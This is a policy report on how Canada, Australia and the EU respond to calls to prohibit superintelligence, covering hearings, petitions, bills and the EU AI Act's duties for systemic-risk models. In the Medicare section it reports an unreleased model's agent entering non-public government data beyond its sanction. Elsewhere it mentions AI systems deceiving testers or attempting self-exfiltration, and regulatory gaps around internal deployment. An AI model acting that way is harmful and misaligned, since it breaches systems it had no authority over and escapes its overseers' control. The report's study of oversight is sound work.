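In 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as Part 3 of Bill C-27. According to Piovesan, it would have required companies to consider the context in which they used AI, determine its potential impact and take proportionate precautions. The bill would also have created an AI and data commissioner inside the industry department. It lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the session before Parliament had passed it.

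Because C-27 lapsed, Canadian legislators could not give campaigners the easiest answer available to their European counterparts, that a law on powerful AI already existed. Even if it had passed, C-27 might not have covered a laboratory that was developing a superintelligence but had not yet released it, because the bill was built around how companies use AI. Tessari L'Allié's organisation had tried to fill that gap in its recommendations on the bill, which identified unacceptable capabilities such as commandeering resources.

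At a Standing Committee on Science and Research hearing on 12 February 2026, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas of the Bloc asked who would have the legal authority to immediately stop an AI system if it caused serious harm in Canada the next morning (*Evidence*, 2026). Peter Lewis, research chair in trustworthy AI at Ontario Tech University, said he was not a lawyer and could not comment. Blanchette-Joncas asked whether any other witness could help, and noted that he saw none.

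He had more success with Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who had served on the government's AI task force. Owen confirmed that Canada had no truly independent authority overseeing AI. Blanchette-Joncas then made his remark to Owen about the lack of any mechanism for superintelligence. Owen replied more narrowly that no existing mechanism distinguished superintelligence from specialised AI, but that he did not know whether the government had emergency powers, such as blocking a service, that might work against runaway harms.

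The panel's four specialists, one of them an adviser to the government on safety, could not tell a member of Parliament who would be in charge, but the exchange does not establish that Canada would be legally helpless. Instead of a new AI law, Owen preferred to revive two lapsed bills, on online harms and on consumer privacy, and extend them to chatbots and other AI products.

### The minister, the strategy and the Senate report

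Solomon appeared before the ethics committee on 5 February 2026, after ten invitations by Thériault's count. Three days earlier, members had heard from Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (*Evidence*, 2026), the organisation behind the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

In his opening statement to the committee on 5 February (*Evidence*, 2026), Solomon described a forthcoming strategy with three pillars, "build, empower and protect". Under "protect", he mentioned the safety institute, privacy law and the protection of children online. He called AI safety a global challenge that requires global cooperation but did not mention superintelligence.

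The three members who questioned him first did not mention it either, so he faced little pressure to answer the demand. Barrett asked about a tax agency chatbot that, he said, had cost 18 million dollars and gave wrong information 66 per cent of the time. Lapointe asked for more detail on the strategy. Even Thériault, who had wanted a global ban ten days earlier, spent his six minutes on the public consultation. The ministry had used AI to analyse more than 11,000 responses, and 160 academics, lawyers and civil society groups had complained that the process favoured business interests.

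Solomon also told the committee that "sovereignty is a form of safety", meaning Canadian data centres and companies. These would protect the country if a foreign supplier cut off its computing power, but they would not help against loss of control, because the campaigners argue that a Canadian superintelligence would be as dangerous as an American one.

The government published the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, within days of the launch of ControlAI's Canadian statement. It therefore cannot have been a considered reply to the signatories, though ministers had had six months to consider Leahy's testimony. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology welcomed the strategy in an interim report later that month, highlighting its emphasis on Canadian values, its commitment to create AI-related jobs, its priority sectors and its promise to work with other countries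 towards safe AI.

That interim report is the clearest evidence of how far the warnings had moved a committee. The senators had heard 29 witnesses, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and recorded that many experts had warned them of an existential threat to humanity from AI approaching superintelligence. None of their seven recommendations called for a prohibition. The closest was that the government "urgently develop and implement a comprehensive legal framework", with an independent regulator and rigorous testing of AI systems before deployment.

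The campaigners think the danger begins when somebody builds the system, so they would consider testing before deployment too late. In the same recommendation, the senators also want the precautionary principle to guide the new law. They explain it as a rule that, where there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone decisions. Although the committee did not do so, anyone who accepts the experts' warning could use that principle to argue for a ban on development.

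The senators stopped taking evidence for the report on 8 May, before the campaign statement came out, and ControlAI does not appear among their witnesses or in their list of written submissions. The report therefore does not show that they considered the prohibition and rejected it. One full member of the committee, Paulette Senior, had signed the statement by 19 June, as had Judy A. White, who may sit on the committee ex officio.

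The government acted faster on legislators' worries about children. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would restrict access to social media for people under 16, place duties on chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The social affairs committee was encouraged by the bill but noted that it was not a comprehensive AI law. The government has come closest to Leahy's second recommendation with the 20-country declaration, which Carney signed in September.

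The House industry committee held its last hearing on AI on 16 June. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, expected its report once the House returned in the fall. The social affairs committee must deliver its final report by 31 December 2026. It wants to question Solomon about the strategy and has listed emergency preparedness for superintelligence as a priority topic for further study.

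## Australian signatories and the government's preference for voluntary measures

In Australia, the a​ppeal to politicians to prohibit superintelligence came from PauseAI Australia, a much smaller organisation than ControlAI. The national branch of the PauseAI movement, it has two volunteer co-directors, and its newsletter reached 70 subscribers in January 2026. The group itself wants an international treaty that would halt work on general AI more capable than humans until there is a credible safety plan. In late 2025, however, it asked politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demands a prohibition.

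### Five signatures and one name

In November 2025 PauseAI Australia publicly asked David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory, to sign the statement, and it reports that he agreed. In December the group announced that emails from volunteers and "a question at a live townhall" had prompted five politicians to sign. Pocock is probably one of them, since he seems to have answered the townhall question. The group does not name the other four or say where they sit.

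The federal parliament has 226 seats, so five signatures would amount to 2.2 per cent if all five politicians sat there. But Australia's state and territory parliaments have more than 600 further seats, and the group has worked closely with members of the ACT's 25-seat Legislative Assembly. Two of them, Laura Nuttall of the Greens and Peter Cain of the Liberals, read aloud from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI, at the group's event in Canberra on 7 October 2025. They are plausible signatories, but the event took place two weeks before the Future of Life Institute launched its statement, and reading from the book doesn't show that they agree with its conclusion. The number of federal signatories is therefore between one and five, assuming that Pocock kept his word.

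Even one senator is a good result for an organisation with 70 newsletter subscribers. But a signature on this statement is less conspicuous than one on ControlAI's Canadian list, because the Future of Life Institute has collected more than 70,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A hesitant Australian MP would therefore find it harder to see which colleagues had already signed.

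PauseAI Australia continued its campaign in April 2026, emailing every Liberal MP and senator about existential risk and sending its subscribers advice on getting their own MPs to sign. Its log up to that month lists no signatures after the first five.

### Petition EN7777

The group had already tried a more formal route. In September 2025 its petition to the House of Representatives, numbered EN7777, was open for 30 days and attracted 168 signatures, in a country with about 18 million enrolled voters. The petitioners made two requests:

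- a law under which all future frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, must pass rigorous independent safety evaluations;
- Australian advocacy for a treaty that would halt work on frontier AI until countries had set up safety mechanisms worldwide.

Neither is a prohibition of superintelligence, though the first, under which a system must "pass" an evaluation, could come close to one in practice. If David Krueger is right that developers could not currently satisfy any effective safety rule, an honest evaluator would have to fail every sufficiently powerful system.

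The industry minister replied in December. According to PauseAI Australia, the minister declined to commit to mandatory evaluations or to advocate a pause treaty, and pointed to voluntary measures instead. This account comes from a disappointed petitioner, but it fits what the government was doing at the time. It does not suggest that the minister rejected the argument or disputed the danger. The petition had 168 signatures, so the minister was under no political pressure to do more.

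### What Hill, Leigh and Pocock asked for

Some members of the governing Labor Party had spoken about the danger without being prompted by a petition. Julian Hill, then a backbencher, raised it in the House on 6 February 2023, almost four months before the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. *Action by governments to grapple with the impact of AGI* (2023), the published text of his speech, opens with two passages that ChatGPT wrote for him. Hill then warns that the plausible risks of artificial general intelligence include "the disruptive, the catastrophic and the existential". He admits that "existential" is alarmist, and says he drew much of his argument from an article by the researchers Wim Naudé and Otto Barten.

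Hill thought that governments would have to act together, as they had on nuclear weapons and, belatedly, on climate change, but he wanted them to investigate. He suggested a white paper, an expert or parliamentary inquiry, a permanent commission, an intergovernmental body that Australia would help to assemble, or some combination of these. One question he wanted answered was how likely anyone was to achieve AGI. He did not call for a ban, which would have been odd while that question was open.

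Andrew Leigh, an economist and the assistant minister for productivity, has been more explicit about extinction. De Silva reports in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* that Leigh prepared a lecture for the Tasmanian Economic Society naming rogue AI and an engineered pandemic as the most likely ways for humanity to end within a century. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for such a catastrophe. Ord's figure covers every source of risk and includes disasters that people would survive but that civilisation would never recover from, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

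Leigh's fear is partly political. He argued that a government or company with machine intelligence far beyond the human level could gain such a large advantage that competition, elections and diplomacy could no longer constrain it. This could happen even if the developer kept full control of its system. Leigh proposed clamping down on recursive self-improvement and encouraging "wise AI" that recognises its own uncertainty.

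Connor Leahy had asked Canadian legislators for something similar to the first proposal. A strict enough limit might prevent superintelligence without an explicit ban. But Leigh offered the idea only as something policymakers could consider, and de Silva lists him among the senior Labor figures who had argued for a light touch on AI. In February 2026, PauseAI Australia asked Leigh at a book event whether researchers' predictions of existential risk meant that there should be red lines for AI development. He said yes but did not specify any, so his answer does not amount to support for prohibiting superintelligence.

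Pocock is the only one of the three known to have committed to prohibition. He did so recently, when he promised a questioner at a public meeting that he would sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*. He had put far more work into his formal position on AI, which he set out in November 2024 at the end of a Senate inquiry. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) recommended mandatory guardrails for AI in the next sitting period, money for a national AI safety centre, stronger copyright law, and a ban on AI in electoral material before the next election. The ban was meant to address deepfakes, which the head of the electoral commission had told senators were spreading faster. Pocock did not recommend prohibiting superintelligence, but the statement came out 11 months later, so the omission does not mean that he had considered the idea and rejected it.

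### From mandatory guardrails to a safety institute

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired it, with a Greens senator as deputy. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists Pocock and two senators from the conservative Coalition among the full members. The committee's final report in November made 13 recommendations. According to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*, the first three called for a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly count general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as high-risk.

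The proposal would have subjected the most capable models to stricter testing and transparency rules. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the committee objected to the companies' secrecy and market power, their use of copyrighted and personal data, and their "disappointing avoidance" of senators' questions. These concerns had little to do with extinction, so legislators who had no view on superintelligence could support rules that might also have made it safer.

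In September 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary AI safety standard. It finished consulting on mandatory guardrails in early October, but then paused them. In *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety*, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia attributes the pause to an international trend towards deregulation led by the United States. The government eventually decided to rely on existing laws. By March 2026 it had also dropped its plan for an advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026). The two legal scholars thought the official safety plan amounted to little more than a single bullet point.

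The government took 17 months, until April 2026, to respond to the Senate committee. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, complained in an open letter that it had ignored both the misuse of very capable models and loss of control. *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* compares this to answering a report on adopting nuclear energy without discussing physical safety. The comparison is only partly fair, because the senators had not concentrated on those dangers either. Jay thinks that AI systems could evade human oversight within two to five years, and that development would need to pause if they could not be aligned with moral values.

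Jay did welcome the decision to create an Australian AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Campaigners had asked for an institute long before they asked for a ban. Australia promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create or expand such a body, and in August Australians for AI Safety (2024) published an open letter calling for one. The group's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, runs Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term risks. Before the May 2025 federal election, Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul commitment without an institute, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*. Pocock had recommended creating one, but neither major party had taken a position.

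Australians for AI Safety campaigned in that election for the institute and for an AI law with mandatory guardrails, and published a scorecard of candidates' positions. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* cited forecasts of a roughly 40 per cent chance of a hung parliament, in which a few independents like Pocock could have extracted concessions. Labor instead won a large majority, but the government still announced the institute before the end of 2025. PauseAI Australia says this achieved one of its three main policy goals, but others had pressed for the institute earlier and the government had already promised it to its partners at Seoul.

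Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, has since explained the institute's purpose in language close to the campaigners'. He said AI systems are already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way", and that governments should deal with this while it is confined to the laboratory. But he drew a different conclusion from theirs, arguing that safety and innovation are partners and that countries that build in safety early will "capture the prize". Anyone who expects such a reward from advanced AI has good reason to fund testing but little reason to support a ban. The institute was already testing frontier models by then, but no Australian law yet required companies to undergo independent evaluation.

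### Before the Medicare disclosure

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sounded readier to regulate. In a speech at Sydney University, he asked his audience to imagine that the world had limited social media a decade earlier, and said it now had the same choice with AI (quoted in GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up*, 2026). Parliament established a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, and the Coalition claimed credit for the idea. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, said the committee would study national security, productivity, living standards, data sovereignty and the adequacy of existing laws. The petition on GetUp's site objected that the committee had 14 terms of reference, 16 working days for submissions and only one independent member, and voiced suspicion that the major parties had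 already agreed on the findings.

On 7 September Andrew Gee, an independent MP from rural New South Wales, introduced the AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill. The bill would require certain advanced AI systems to have mechanisms for restricting, suspending or shutting them down, and would allow the government to intervene in serious cases. It would also halt construction and major expansion of AI data centres until Parliament had established safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium.

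That structure resembles the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but Gee would apply it to buildings and let existing data centres keep operating. His proposal also appealed to people with no particular fear of AI. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) quotes Michael McCormack, the MP for neighbouring Riverina, who wanted a pause because of water and power use. Dai Le, the independent who seconded the motion, said her concern was "not about stopping the technology". Gee's proposal was a private member's bill, and the House had not scheduled further debate on it.

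The Australian Greens' demands at about this time were also mostly about everyday harms. In *Protect Australians From AI*, the party asked for control over personal data, explanations of automated decisions, consultation with workers and cuts to data centres' emissions.

In September, Albanese travelled to the United States, where he joined the leaders of Finland, Norway, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission in a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that he also called for a pact between the United States and China, similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control. This was closer to the second demand of petition EN7777 than anything the minister had offered in December, but it was not a call for a pause, since both countries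 could keep building stronger systems if they followed the rules. The article also reports that the government was developing legislation on the risks of AI.

### The breach and the hearing

All of this happened before the public knew about a breach involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. On 18 June 2026 an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public Medicare statistics on a government website. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an American AI company. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Albanese disclosed the breach two weeks later. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records.

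The disclosure came a day after the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and set prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports both events. In Australia, the two parliamentary inquiries that took up the breach focused on oversight.

Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator, was leading a separate Senate inquiry into how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. She asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear before it. Al Bayan's *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»* (Australian inquiry with OpenAI and Anthropic) quotes her as wanting a frank discussion of effective and lasting regulation for the industry.

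The joint committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised, and the company confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. He said OpenAI would welcome a mandatory reporting regime, which the government was already considering.

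Prohibiting superintelligence would not have prevented the breach, because the agent was not superintelligent. Kwon described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated", and there is no sign that the agent resisted attempts to stop it. Campaigners could still reasonably use the breach as evidence, because the developer had not intended its AI system to breach the systems of a government on another continent and took about two months to notice. Australian politicians were angriest about the 12 weeks between the breach and the email. A reporting law would deal with that delay directly, and the company responsible favoured one.

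On 12 October, ahead of the committee's final report, Briskey and her Liberal deputy, Jonno Duniam, sent Albanese their early recommendations. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report, lists independent safety audits by experts with access to company systems, prompt incident reporting with clear deadlines, and monitoring of the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Companies training frontier models in Australia would also have to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, early access to new models.

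The breach probably explains the emphasis on reporting, and it gave members of both major parties a reason to ask for the same thing quickly. It explains less of the demand for audits, since the Senate committee had wanted stricter testing in 2024 and PauseAI Australia's petitioners had asked for independent evaluation in 2025. The government's legislative plans were also public before Albanese disclosed the breach, though ministers may already have known more than voters did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

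On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules. The government had thus accepted a good part of the first demand of petition EN7777, eleven months after declining to commit to it. The remaining difference is that companies would have to allow an evaluation but not pass it. A company could comply with the evaluation rule and still release, or continue to train, a system that worried the evaluators, unless the regulator also had the power to stop it.

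The committee's final report followed, with 46 recommendations. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary dated 2 December by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes evaluators who would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad, as most leading developers do, could meet the requirements through the international network of safety institutes. The committee also wanted penalties for non-compliance, more money for the Australian institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. These measures would allow the development of more powerful systems under supervision rather than prohibit it, and they still needed legislation, which the government had expected to pass in early 2027.

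## What the EU AI Act requires of the most capable models

Unlike their Canadian counterparts, European legislators have had an AI statute to cite since the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that the EU chose binding rules when most regulators elsewhere had settled for ethics guidelines and recommendations. One chapter of the Act covers the most capable models. Whether it could function as a prohibition depends largely on whether the developer wants to sell its model in Europe.

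### Which models the rules cover

The chapter applies to general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The model is the trained program, while a chatbot or coding assistant built around it is an "AI system". Some provisions apply to only one of the two.

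The Commission, the EU's executive, added a rough numerical test in guidelines of July 2025. It is based on the number of floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, that a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is 10^23, up from 10^22 in the draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Any plausible superintelligence would be general enough to qualify.

Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 operations. At that point, the Act requires developers to notify the Commission and start managing the risk. PauseAI's proposed treaty uses the same threshold, but would require developers to guarantee safety before training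 a model above it.

A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The rules could therefore still cover a superintelligence built with little computing power. Such a model might go unnoticed for longer, though, because developers know in advance how much computing power they will use but have to test a model to find out what it can do.

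The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models worry that the AI Act's threshold will cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, they say they wrote it for about five to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. Unless it does, its staff may spend much of their time on models that raise no particular concern.

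### What developers must do

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies reserve computing power well ahead of a large training run, so they usually know before they start that they will pass the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

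Article 55 of the EU AI Act then imposes four duties. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use";
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
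- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The second matters most to the argument about superintelligence because it mentions development, so EU legislators evidently accepted that a model could be dangerous before anyone sold it.

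The reporting duty is weaker than it sounds because it covers only serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a laboratory might cause none of these, although campaigners want governments to hear about such warnings.

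None of the four duties requires a company to seek permission, and the Act does not require a licence to train a model. A company can therefore start training on the day it notifies the Commission.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the Code of Practice gives more detail on what a company should do. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign. If a company with a systemic-risk model follows neither the Code nor an official European standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the text of Article 55 reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

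Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code's definition of loss of control is close to the campaigners'. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. That ability would make recursive self-improvement possible.

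For each of the four risks, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. A tier might resemble one of the thresholds in Anthropic's internal policy, which is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The signatory describes which safeguards each tier would require, tests the model, leaves a safety margin in case the tests miss something, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

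Signatories commit to "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its sale or use, if they find its risks acceptable. If they do not find the risks acceptable, or can foresee that they soon will not, they must reduce them before continuing. This conditional halt on training is the closest the EU's rules for these models come to what the campaigners want. The Code's preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

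The company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office can read the criteria and object to them, but it has no formal vote on whether the company proceeds.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. It can also evaluate a model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

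Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a company comply with its general duties, or that it take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the company restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may talk to the company first, and the Commission can make any commitments from those talks binding.

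Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. A fine of that size is a serious deterrent to careless paperwork, but it is less clear that it would deter a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions.

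As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model, or restricted or withdrawn a model. Two months is too short to conclude that it is reluctant to act. Staffing may be a better reason to doubt enforcement. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work.

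### A company begins training

Suppose an American company sells AI products in Europe, has signed the Code, and decides to train a model it hopes will be superintelligent. It intends to release the model in the EU. It plans to use 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, at a steady rate over 100 days. Training would reach the threshold by the end of the first day.

| Stage | The company's main duty | Who learns of it | Who could stop it |
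|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notify the Commission | The Commission | The company |
| Training | Test at checkpoints, reduce risks, secure the model | The AI Office, mainly through the company's safety framework | The company, and arguably the Commission |
| Internal use before release | Continue the same work | The AI Office, if the company reports it | The company, and arguably the Commission |
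| Release in the EU | Complete a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report | The AI Office, and the public | The Commission, within the EU |
| After release | Monitor the model and report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission, within the EU |

The notification must show that the model meets the criterion, but it need not mention superintelligence. The AI Office would probably learn about that from the safety framework, in which a signatory explains how it will manage systemic risk. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after that. In it, the company must estimate when it expects one of its models to pass the highest risk tier that any of them has reached. If the estimate were honest, the AI Office would know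 within about five weeks of the notification that the company expected to have a more dangerous model than any it already had.

Suppose a test on day 50 of a 100-day training run shows the model deceiving its testers. If the company judges the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to deal with the problem before training any further. If the company judges the risk acceptable, the Commission could open an evaluation and then request measures to reduce the risk. It is unclear whether those measures could include stopping the run. Article 93 does not mention training, and the powers it lists to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern the market. The Commission could reasonably argue that because Article 55 covers risks from development, suspending development must be one way to mitigate them, but nobody seems to have tested this argument. The Commission would also have to get access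 to the model, examine it and give the company a hearing in the remaining 50 days.

Some lawyers would dispute that the company had any duties at this stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, the company could train a model for 100 days and have no duties to the Commission until release.

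This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. A developer must notify once it learns that its model *will* meet the criterion, which would make little sense if duties began at release, and Article 55 would have no reason to mention development. The more natural interpretation, which the Code supports explicitly, is that once a company is preparing a model for the EU market, its duties cover the model's whole life. The exclusions then protect developers who are still experimenting. But a company that wanted to delay its duties could claim that it had not yet decided whether to release the model in Europe, which would be difficult to disprove.

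The period between training and release may be the most worrying. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A company could use a finished superintelligence to run its research for that long before release.

When a model is released, the Commission clearly has the power to keep it out of the EU or to have it withdrawn later. The company would still own the model and could keep using it in California and selling it outside the EU.

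### Models that stay inside the company

The same company might decide never to release the model and to use it only to design the next one. The European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers that the rules bind any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its offices. Whether they bind this company therefore depends on whether it can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone.

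The AI Act can apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, it does so if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This follows Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, which says that such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*).

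Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has examined most closely whether the Act covers internal use. He considers the question open but leans towards yes. His best argument has two steps. Companies seldom use a bare model, because it can do little without tools, permissions and access to other software, and adding these turns it into an AI system. Recital 97 then treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that excluding internal use would be perverse, since the Act would cover weaker systems that companies use internally but not the strongest ones.

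This argument works well for a company with engineers in Dublin or Munich who use the system, but badly for one whose model never leaves the United States, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will interpret those words. He also suggests relying on Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their systems, for example when a company shares its AI's research results with European staff. But that provision refers to AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 apply to models, so a company could fall under the Act in this way and still have no duty to assess the risk of losing control of its model.

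If the company kept the model and all its output outside the EU, the Act would almost certainly not apply. The word "always" in a recital cannot change that, because EU courts do not let a recital override an article.

The Medicare breach in Australia shows that an unreleased model can do harm abroad. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Belgian website instead, the Commission would have had to decide whether it could investigate a model that was not on the EU market. OpenAI sells other models in Europe, which gives the Commission some practical leverage over the company, but the Act's duties apply to each model separately.

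### Research and defence

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act models and systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A commercial laboratory could not easily claim this exemption for a model it hoped to sell or use to improve its products. A public research institute trying to build superintelligence out of curiosity would have a better claim.

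The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH counts work in controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, but not work related to products or production processes. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, but not work on making training more efficient. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific.

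Governments may read the exclusions more broadly. In 2025, members of the Bundestag asked the German government what it required of the AI projects it funds to prevent AI systems from modifying themselves. The government answered in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (Risks from autonomous behaviour of AI systems and measures by the federal government; Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) that most of these projects were research and development and came under the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

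Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The provision mentions systems rather than models, so a company that sold the same model to an army and the public would still have to meet the Act's obligations for that model. The Act would not cover a superintelligence that a defence ministry built for itself. Several campaigners for a ban think a military race is the most likely way for governments to end up building one.

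### Two readings of the same law

The argument that the Act already governs the risk is stronger than campaigners usually acknowledge. The Act's recitals refer to unintended problems of control and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Article 55 covers development, the Code lists loss of control as a risk, and the Commission can remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. David Krueger argues that strict enforcement would amount to a ban for any company that wanted to sell in Europe. A legislator who agrees can reasonably prefer more staff for the AI Office to another statement.

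In February 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told members of the European Parliament that the AI Act was important but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to build superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and modelled it on European product safety law. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later. The Act's first stated purpose is still to improve the functioning of the internal market, according to the text of Article 1 reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Product safety law mostly controls what companies may sell. That works for a toaster, because a faulty one does little damage before it is sold, but campaigners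 for a prohibition argue that superintelligence would be dangerous while still being developed.

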